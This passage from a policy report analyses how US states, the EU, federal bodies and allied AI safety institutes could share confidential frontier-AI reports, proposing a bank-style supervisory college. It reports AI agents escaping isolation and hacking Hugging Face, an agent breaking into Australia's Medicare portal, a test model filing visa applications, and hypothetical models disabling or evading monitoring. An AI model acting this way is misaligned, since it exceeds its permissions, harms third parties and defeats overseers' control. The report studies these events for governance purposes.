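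### Reports to American states

California, New York and Illinois cover almost the same companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figures. An equally capable model trained with less computing than the threshold falls outside all three laws.

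Large developers must publish some information, including their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Allied governments can read these documents online, so they need sharing arrangements only for what developers report in confidence.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the laws define narrowly. An incident qualifies in any of four cases:

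- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

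A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Suppose Alder, a hypothetical developer with offices in New York, Illinois and California, discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has disabled part of its monitoring and hidden the fact. If the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, Alder must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California by 16 March. Alder only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement", whereas a bank examiner's report on a comparable failure would run to many pages.

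The states also require developers to summarize the risks from using their own models internally. Developers often use a model in their own research long before they release it, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased model. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but found a way to communicate, reached the internet and together hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

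Alder must send each state a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from such internal use, normally every three months. It doesn't have to send the assessment itself. The states can fine it for materially false statements, but none of the laws provides for regular government inspections like the ones banks undergo. Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 it requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Illinois then receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so its officials may never see the full version.

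### Whether a state can send a report abroad

California's Office of Emergency Services receives both kinds of report and can pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the same list. The law doesn't expressly forbid sending a report to foreign governments, but they aren't on the list, so a court could well infer that the legislature meant to leave them out.

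The rules for internal-use summaries are tighter. California names recipients for incident reports but not for the summaries, so it is unclear whether the state can send them even to the federal government. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois names the same recipients for incident reports and restricts access to the summaries in the same way. In both states, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, developers' cybersecurity and national security before they pass on an incident report.

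New York gives its officials much more freedom. They can send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a term the New York State Senate did not define. It could include a foreign government, especially since one reason for sharing is to coordinate with other agencies. Officials may consider the risk to trade secrets but don't have to. They also don't have to get a promise of secrecy from the recipient, which bank and drug regulators almost always do.

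The New York office is also part of a bank supervisor, the state's Department of Financial Services. It has already opened registration for large developers, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The department is used to handling confidential files, and Narayan suggests that it could share AI reports with other states on a platform financial regulators already use. Sharing them with another country would be more delicate, because the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. States often sign non-binding documents with foreign authorities, so an MoU like those between bank supervisors might be possible, but a New York official who sent Alder's summary to London would be relying on an untested reading of a new law.

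All three states exempt the reports from their own public records laws. New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. But a state's exemption can't bind a foreign government, which would have to protect the reports under its own law.

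California or Illinois could instead send an incident report to the federal government and let it decide whether to tell an ally. But the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Bank supervisors have that authority under section 3109, and the FDA has it under section 708(c). Congress has not granted similar authority for AI reports. A federal official could probably pass on a general warning, but would have to be more careful with details of how a model works.

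In an emergency, the company might have to warn a foreign government directly. If Alder discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require it to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. None of the laws requires this authority to be American, so if the people in danger were in Sydney, it might well be Australian.

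The states may stop receiving the reports. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet some requirements by complying with a sufficiently similar federal standard. Developers could then send incident reports to the federal government instead of California, but New York would still require a copy. Congress could also override the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls one such bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrides so many state laws.

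Allied governments will at least be able to read what the states publish. Each year, California must produce an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There are so few large developers that the states may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous.

### Washington and Brussels

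The US government gets some of its information from developers by agreement. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give it access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

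The framework's confidentiality rules are not public. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So allies can't tell from public documents whether the government may show them its test results, or whether it has promised developers that it won't. Drug companies, by contrast, can read the FDA's rules on sharing information abroad before they submit anything.

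The European Union has the clearest channel for receiving reports from AI developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer that puts a new model on the market sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, the risks the developer found, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose.

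Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. They must ask only for data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The article's last paragraph allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. This provision is close to the rule for bank supervisors and doesn't require the developer's consent.

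If British authorities wanted to read the model report that Alder sent to the Commission, they would first need such an arrangement with the Commission, which would have to be satisfied that they could protect the report. An MoU about joint research would probably not be enough.

The EU has the best legal route for sharing reports, but the American states have a stronger right to regular information about models that companies use only internally. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it may not apply to one that Alder uses only for its own research in California.

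| Report | Who receives it | Could a foreign government get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports in California and Illinois | State emergency agency, and in Illinois also the attorney general | Not on the list of recipients |
| Internal-use summaries in California and Illinois | State emergency agency | No provision for sharing |
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries in New York | Department of Financial Services | Possibly, as a "governmental entity" |
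| Tests under the US voluntary framework | Federal government | Terms not public |
| EU model reports and serious incident reports | AI Office | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |

### Agreements between governments and between firms

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes have signed agreements with each other, but these mostly concern how to test models. The British and American institutes signed the first in April 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing, research insights, access to models and staff transfers as parts of the partnership.

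Sharing access to an unreleased model is more sensitive than sharing research, because the model is among a developer's most valuable secrets. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The developers had agreed to this, much as a drug company agrees to a joint review under Project Orbis. The partnership's published summary does not provide for either institute to pass on a company's confidential reports without the company's agreement.

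The United Kingdom and Australia signed an MoU in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: to share information and expertise on emerging capabilities, risks and testing methods, to do research together, and to support the international network of institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* mentions only best practices in evaluation and research findings. According to the law firm Hunton, the two countries also expect to exchange staff and work on the use of AI in cyberattack and defence.

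"Information on emerging capabilities and risks" could include what a developer told one institute in confidence, but neither government's published description mentions confidential company information or explains what a recipient may do with it, whom it may tell, or what happens if a court demands it. Bank supervisors' MoUs cover all of these points. The British institute could tell its Australian counterpart that models in general were getting better at hacking, but it would need permission from another source to pass on Alder's report about one model.

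The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the same limitation. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and it took its present name a year later. Its published aims cover research, common testing methods and guidance on interpreting the results. The members' first joint test used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so nobody had to share a company's secrets. Joint work on open models can still build the personal trust that bank supervisors value. But the network is open to countries with different secrecy laws, and nothing it has published commits them to protecting each other's confidential files.

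Developers have gone further in sharing information with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, these are weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards; threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance through biological weapons or cyberattacks.

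Allied governments want much the same information. The forum has a mandate to set up information sharing among industry, civil society and government, but only its member firms have signed this agreement. The firms have reason to cooperate on these subjects because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. They have much less reason to tell each other how they train their models or what has gone wrong internally.

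### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page without a password. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems.

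The OpenAI agent that accessed Australia's Medicare portal saw both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI described these as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026).

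The direct damage seems to have been small. Albanese was angrier about the delay, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. By its own account, it found the activity only in mid-August, while reviewing its earlier tests after the Hugging Face incident, so it knew about the breach for almost four weeks before telling Australia. It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

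The warning then took a long time to reach the right people. OpenAI had sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments. Staff checked the inbox once a day. They read the message on 11 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which covers officials' emails and texts, shows that there were also delays in Canberra. Earlier that month, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

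Better sharing between governments would have helped only if another government had known about the breach first, and there is no public sign that one did. California's law was already in force, but OpenAI probably didn't have to report the breach under it. As far as anyone knows, the breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, and it doesn't obviously fit the provision on models that deceive their developer. Even if OpenAI had reported it, California had clear authority to tell the US federal government but no clear authority to tell the Australian government.

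The UK-Australia MoU was also already in place, announced 24 days before the breach, but the UK could not tell Australia something it didn't know itself. Bank supervisors have a similar problem when someone hides a loss from all of them, as Daiwa's bond trader in New York did for more than a decade, but they have the power to send in examiners. Australia depended on OpenAI to discover what its agent had done, decide that it mattered and write to the right address. A duty to report less serious incidents to the affected country would have saved up to four weeks, and a dedicated contact could have saved several more days, but neither would have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

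### What Anthropic would not publish

The evidence about a developer's research that a government would most like to check may also be the most useful to the company's competitors. On 5 November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

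METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress gives governments less time to prepare for each new model.

Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. That is a serious reason, because if the evidence included research methods that worked, Anthropic could have lost its lead by publishing it and sped up the whole industry, which is part of what worries people about AI. But the redactions make it hard for anyone else to check METR's estimate.

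A bank's most sensitive secrets are usually about its weaknesses, and they become less damaging once the bank fixes the problem or fails. Anthropic's secrets here are more like a drug company's manufacturing process, which is useful to a competitor until it becomes common knowledge. Governments would therefore have to worry about which companies a recipient might favour. An ally with its own AI developer could keep the report from the public and still let it influence the advice or funding it gave that developer. Australia probably has less financial interest in Anthropic's methods than a country trying to build a competitor.

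Summaries don't fully solve this. An Irish bank examiner can take home three figures from a long report and use them to add up Tarn's loans. But someone who wants to know whether AI is really doubling the speed of research has to look at how the company measured it, what its researchers did and what else could explain the change. METR could do this because it saw the material before Anthropic redacted it.

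METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. This is a reason for caution about the internal-use summaries that developers send to the American states, because developers write those themselves. A state official relying only on Anthropic's August account would have underestimated how fast its research was moving, and so would an ally who received that account from the state.

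## What a college for an AI developer would look like

The following design is an illustration, with an invented report and invented figures. In April 2027 Alder, the hypothetical AI developer, tells the US government that AI now does much of its research. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and Japan learn that the report exists and want to know what is in it. It has six parts:

- an estimate that Alder's models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier, with a forecast that the next one will be ready in August;
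- the data behind the estimate;
- a new training method that accounts for much of the speedup;
- test results for an unreleased model that is very good at hacking;
- a list of weaknesses in Alder's own computer security;
- an account of how a group of AI agents got around Alder's monitoring.

The allies have a practical reason to ask. If the next model arrives in August rather than the following spring, their hospitals and power companies have less time to fix flaws before attackers can use something similar. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that early notice lets governments prepare their cyber defences and lets testers keep staff available. Governments that first hear about a powerful model from a company's blog post may also overreact. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to give trusted actors, "including their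 respective home governments", details too sensitive to publish, but they made no specific promise to tell other governments.

Current American law wouldn't require Alder to write such a full report, since the states require only summaries. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers file quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research, and file again whenever something material changes. The government would keep the filings confidential and publish an aggregate report each year. The illustration assumes that Congress has passed a similar law.

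### Who acts for the United States

At least two federal bodies could be Alder's home authority. One is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, which has the more powerful members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. Another is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the American AI safety institute.

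CAISI is the home authority in this design because its staff do the same kind of work as their counterparts in London and Canberra. In the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow and colleagues (2024) warn that the habits and laws of national security work, such as arms export rules, tend to obstruct cooperation among several countries. They think civilian leadership may also help sustain political support for such cooperation. But CAISI would need money and a clear mandate. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and that the White House define each agency's role.

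Allies also need to know whom to ask. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) recommends that Congress appoint one coordinator to receive and distribute reports on dual-use capabilities, which both attackers and legitimate users could exploit. CAISI would do this for Alder's filings and for copies of its reports to the states, so an Australian official wouldn't have to write separately to California, New York and the Pentagon.

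CAISI must also be able to check what Alder tells it, because otherwise it would be passing on Alder's opinion of itself. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that bank-style supervision would let officials build expertise and early warning systems before they know enough to write detailed rules. The drawbacks it lists include capture by the industry and new security vulnerabilities from sharing information. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would also let the government send accredited private experts to examine a developer when there was cause.

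### The legal gateway

Congress could model CAISI's power to share information abroad on the laws for bank supervisors and the FDA. CAISI could send conclusions and test results to a foreign authority if it found that sharing them served public safety and if the recipient promised in writing to keep them secret. It could send trade secrets only to an authority that CAISI's director had certified as able to protect them. The law would also stop people from using American lawsuits or access requests to obtain whatever the allies sent back.

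Copying the drug law word for word would not work. Its provision for sharing inspection findings covers only what the foreign government could have obtained itself, and no ally has the power to inspect Alder's research in California. Its provision for sharing information about dangerous drugs fits better, but faster research hasn't hurt anyone by itself, so Congress would probably have to allow sharing when it helps governments assess a catastrophic risk.

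CAISI would ask for Alder's consent before sharing its methods, and would need a specific safety reason to share them without it. It could share conclusions without consent, as the FDA can when it sends a warning. The Basel Committee expects home supervisors to tell a bank who belongs to its college, and CAISI would tell Alder the same. Knowing who the readers are might make Alder a little more guarded, but probably less so than finding out later would.

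The recipients need suitable laws too. The EU already has confidentiality rules in Article 78 of its AI Act. The UK, Australia and Japan would each need a duty of secrecy that binds their authority's staff and contractors, and an exemption for the shared information from their own public-access laws. Suppose CAISI has assessed the UK, the EU and Australia by the time Alder reports, but not yet Japan. An uneven start is realistic, as the FDA took about twenty months to recognise all the EU's national drug inspectorates.

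### Who sits where

The four members of the core college are CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Japan starts in the wider group with the other members of the international network of institutes, and moves into the core when CAISI finishes its assessment.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would be a quicker choice because its channels already exist and the people who use them have security clearances. When the UK and Canada renewed their AI partnership in October 2026, they agreed to improve information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But using these channels would leave out Japan and the AI Office, which already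 receives Alder's model reports and can act on them. An official who has to warn hospitals may also have no access to an intelligence channel.

Zelikow and colleagues don't think the Five Eyes should be the automatic choice either, because the alliance grew out of cooperation on signals intelligence in the Second World War. They would build on the existing partnership between the American and British institutes and consider each further ally on its merits. They would surround this small circle with a larger one of countries that produce AI or its hardware, which China could join, and a still larger one for scientific discussion. Their inner circle would do more dangerous work than a college, since it would draw out harmful abilities in AI models to learn what enemies might do with them. A college that mainly reads reports can probably safely admit a few more members.

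### What each tier sees

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should send to the international network, based on whether the information might be proprietary and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security.

If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information by default. Thurnherr includes here standards for testing and managing risk, software for running tests, and definitions of an AI incident. If either answer is unclear, they should decide case by case, as with risk estimates, detailed testing methods and test results for models already on sale. If either answer is yes, they should keep the information out of the network for now but might share it with a trusted ally. This covers test results before release, access to unreleased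 models, reports of cyberattacks on developers, and secrets such as model weights and algorithms.

Thurnherr is cautious partly because developers that lose trust in an institute may stop giving it information that the law doesn't require them to disclose. Each extra recipient also raises the risk of a leak. But sharing also benefits the developers' own countries, because common standards spare companies conflicting demands and more institutes can work on the same problems. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that the balance would change if institutes could compel companies to report.

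Applying the two questions to Alder's report might give the following result. The last column is for a few named people whom the core authorities choose to check Alder's evidence.

| Material | Wider group | Core | Named readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of research done by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate that progress has doubled | Later, as a rough range | Yes | Yes |
| Date of the next model | No | Yes | Yes |
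| Data behind the estimate | No | Summary | Yes |
| Training method | No | No | Only what they need to check the estimate |
| Tests of the unreleased model | After release, case by case | Summary | Yes |
| Weaknesses in Alder's security | No | No | No |
| Agents' evasion of monitoring | Anonymised summary | Most of the account | Full account |

The college should start with the first row, even though it looks like paperwork. In comments on a proposed framework for governing AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It added that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

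Suppose Alder reports that AI does 60% of its research tasks. If those tasks used to take up 60 of every 100 hours of work and AI now does them instantly, the same research takes 40 hours and goes 2.5 times as fast. But if they were mostly short tasks that took up only 20 hours, the research still takes 80 hours and goes 1.25 times as fast. Alder could truthfully report 60% in either case, so a host that knew only this figure would learn very little about how much AI speeds up its research.

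The core can check some of what developers report without seeing any secret methods. Belfield suggests that developers report when a training run will start and end, how much computing it will use, what data goes into it and how capable they expect the model to be. These quantities have been related in past training runs, so they should be roughly consistent. If Alder expects a much better model from the same data and computing power, either it has found a better method or its forecast is wrong, and the core can investigate which.

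Each of the four core authorities names two readers. The readers work in a room at CAISI, where Alder can't see which pages concern them. They can run their own calculations on the data, and they take home an agreed conclusion, for example that the evidence supports a speedup of 1.6 to 2.3 times. The college applies the FDA's rule on visiting scientists' financial interests to the readers, and also bars them from working for a rival developer for two years.

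Eight people is few enough for serious vetting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a more ambitious scheme, in which the United States and its allies would develop advanced AI with companies under very strict security. Vetting for such work can cover people's finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and may restrict their travel. According to the paper, requirements like these would probably damage recruitment and slow research if companies applied them widely.

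### Passing the information on

The college adopts originator's consent. If the AI Office wants to tell a French authority about Alder's speedup, it must ask CAISI first, and it can pass on trade secrets only to an authority that has made its own commitment to CAISI. The British institute can tell ministers the main conclusion, because they could hardly prepare without it.

Recipients can use the report only to assess and reduce risks. For example, they could plan their own tests or advise hospitals to fix their software sooner. They couldn't use it to decide which AI company to subsidise or to negotiate a better price from Alder.

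Members of the college will sometimes need to warn other regulators in their own countries. A bank supervisor, for instance, would want to know that Alder's unreleased model can break into banks. *From principles to practice* argues that financial, data protection, competition and telecommunications authorities need to collaborate and share information because language models affect the work of all of them. It gives the British and Canadian forums of digital regulators as examples of this collaboration. Each member of the college would tell CAISI in advance which domestic bodies it might need to warn, and get consent for a standard form of warning that leaves out Alder's name.

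### An emergency on a Saturday

Suppose that in June some of Alder's agents escape a test and break into a hospital's computers in Osaka. Japan still isn't in the core, but the emergency rule applies regardless of tier. Within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect the intrusion, Alder must telephone both CAISI and a Japanese duty desk. The desk is open day and night, unlike the inbox that received Australia's Medicare warning. Alder tells them which systems the agents entered and when, whether the agents are still active, and how to recognise and block them. It can explain in writing later, and the hospital doesn't need to know how Alder trained the model.

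The United States now has a federal duty to report incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May, through a public form on the department's website. The Super Intelligence Force then required all AI companies to report and remedy security incidents, but specified no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. If the form had belonged to Japan's foreign ministry, an American official might have had to decide whether to tell the ministry. The college would settle such questions beforehand.

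If thieves stole the unreleased model, the governments would need to bring in agencies other than the institutes. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes working groups of "defender" agencies, which would receive the coordinator's reports and act on them. Each member of Alder's college would name its defenders in advance, and they would take over from the institutes much as a crisis management group takes over from a bank's college. The defenders could search for the stolen copy and warn likely targets, but only the American authorities could order Alder to shut down its systems in California.

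### Comparing the parts

Some parts of the bank and drug arrangements would work for Alder with few changes, while others depend on powers that AI hosts don't have.

| Part | Banks and medicines | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | The home supervisor leads a bank's college and has its own examiners | CAISI could lead if it had the power to check reports |
| Originator's consent | Standard | Much the same |
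| Limits on use | Mostly supervision or regulation | Easy to write, but misuse would be hard to detect |
| Tier for trade secrets | The FDA shares them under a separate certification | Would also cover evidence for the main conclusion |
| What hosts contribute | Inspections of their own banks or factories | Their own tests and news of local incidents |
| What hosts can do alone | Refuse a licence, ring-fence a subsidiary or withhold approval of a drug | Restrict products, which doesn't stop research abroad |
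| How long secrets matter | For a bank's weakness, often until it fixes the problem or fails | Until rivals find the method or a better one |

The confidentiality promises carry over best because they depend little on the subject of the secret. An official can keep quiet about a training method as easily as about a bad loan. The trade secrets tier is also useful because it lets the authorities share most of a report before they agree on how to handle the trade secrets in it.

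### What hosts can offer or threaten

Australia has no Alder subsidiary worth ring-fencing, but it can restrict Alder's access to Australian customers. Suppose Alder earns 18% of its revenue in the EU, 5% in the UK, 5% in Japan and 2% in Australia. If Australia alone made market access conditional on seeing the report, Alder might leave, and Australian firms would lose a product they like. If all four did so together, Alder would risk losing 30% of its revenue. This threat would work better for obtaining information, which Alder can easily provide, than for making Alder abandon its most productive research.

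Japan and the EU also have leverage through AI hardware. Zelikow and colleagues list Japan and the Netherlands, with the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Israel, as the countries that dominate its supply outside China, so the United States can't easily treat them as having nothing to trade. But stopping shipments of chipmaking equipment over one unread report would be out of proportion, so this leverage matters mainly when governments negotiate the whole arrangement.

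Hosts can also offer developers help. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends that Britain give free evaluations and safety certification to developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to encourage them to take part in its regulatory regime. Alder might value good testing too, especially if several countries accepted the results. The SWIFT arrangement is a useful precedent because the Bank of Japan has a seat although it has no part of SWIFT to supervise.

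The hosts' weakness has one advantage, which is that CAISI may have less reason to deceive them. In the invented banking example, Ireland protected itself in a way that harmed the United States. If Australia learns that Alder's research has sped up, it will mostly improve its computer security, which does the United States no harm. It might also restrict Alder's products, but on the whole, warning an AI host harms the home government less than warning a bank host does. CAISI could still neglect Australia, as bank supervisors tend to neglect small hosts.

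### Methods that stay valuable

Alder can't make a stolen training method useless to the thief, so the design gives most members conclusions without methods. Even so, Thurnherr points out that leaked test results could guide competitors towards research they wouldn't otherwise have thought promising. Just knowing that AI has doubled Alder's progress could do the same, so the wider group gets only a rough range for the increase, some months later.

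Somebody also has to check the conclusions against the evidence, as METR did at Anthropic. The eight readers would do this for the core, and the core's other officials would have to trust their findings. That is probably acceptable, but Alder might still refuse to write the method down clearly if it expects foreign officials to read it. CAISI could partly prevent this by receiving the method separately and showing the readers only the passages they ask for.

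An ally could also favour a domestic rival. Mistral, a French company, competes with the American developers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The rules for readers should stop most deliberate misuse, but what officials read could still influence some decisions about subsidies.

The best reply is that this harm is limited, because a government that knows Alder is ahead but not how it got there can do little more than fund a rival, which many governments already do. If French and British developers also reported through colleges, each government would hold secrets that another wanted protected, and would have more to lose by misusing them. For now, most of the leading developers are American, so the United States would share more than it received.

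### A home government with other plans

A harder problem is that the US government may not want to share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that the US may refuse to give other states access to advanced AI or its benefits. Events in June 2026 support this worry. After the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, the Danish newspaper B.T. (2026) reported.

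In late September the White House asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving new models to the UK AI Security Institute before release. It argued that the companies were American and that the United States should test their models first, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its decision by 11 October.

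The request concerned one of the closest partnerships between any two institutes and needed no change in the law. A college built on a discretionary gateway would be just as easy to suspend. The quick reversal is mildly encouraging, but a host can't plan its defences around a policy that changed twice in a few weeks.

Washington has selfish reasons to share. A stolen model or an escaped agent could attack American companies from a server in Sydney or Osaka, and the local authorities would see it first. Zelikow and colleagues add that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe their work makes many countries safer rather than serving only one. These reasons favour sharing warnings much more than sharing news of an American lead, and Alder's report contains both. CAISI might therefore send the account of the agents promptly and hold back the estimate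 of progress.

Congress could reduce this danger by requiring CAISI to share some information, such as reports of incidents that affect a member's territory, and leaving the rest to its discretion. Like the EU, the hosts could also ask developers for model reports as a condition of selling in their countries, so that they don't depend entirely on CAISI. But this probably wouldn't cover a model that Alder uses only in California.

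### Moving the work elsewhere

Banks moved lending to countries that their supervisors' agreements didn't cover. Alder could try something similar with its research by renting a data centre in a country outside the arrangement and running its agents there. The move would take much less time than opening a bank, because a model's weights are only a very large file.

Consolidated supervision is the natural defence. Alder would have to report all the research it controls, wherever the computers are and whichever subsidiary pays for them. Belfield's list of what developers might report includes the location, ownership and total computing power of the clusters they use for training, which would help CAISI look for gaps. If Alder has 1,000 units of computing power, uses 600 to serve customers and reports research that needs 250, CAISI can ask what the other 150 are used for. CAISI could still miss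 computers that Alder rented through a company it didn't appear to control, just as a supervisor adding up Tarn's loans could miss those booked through such a company.

Moving the whole company would be much harder. Alder would need its researchers to emigrate, and it would still need advanced chips, most of which depend on suppliers in the United States and allied countries. Zelikow and colleagues describe, without endorsing, a scheme in which the leading AI countries share the benefits of safe systems with states that agree to regulate AI at home. The leading countries may enforce the bargain by controlling exports of key hardware. If such a scheme included a duty to report, a country that offered Alder refuge could lose its supply of chips.

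None of this would apply to a developer that had never been part of the arrangement. If a Chinese company made the same discovery as Alder, it would have no duty to tell CAISI, and the college would have to learn about it from intelligence agencies or by examining the model.
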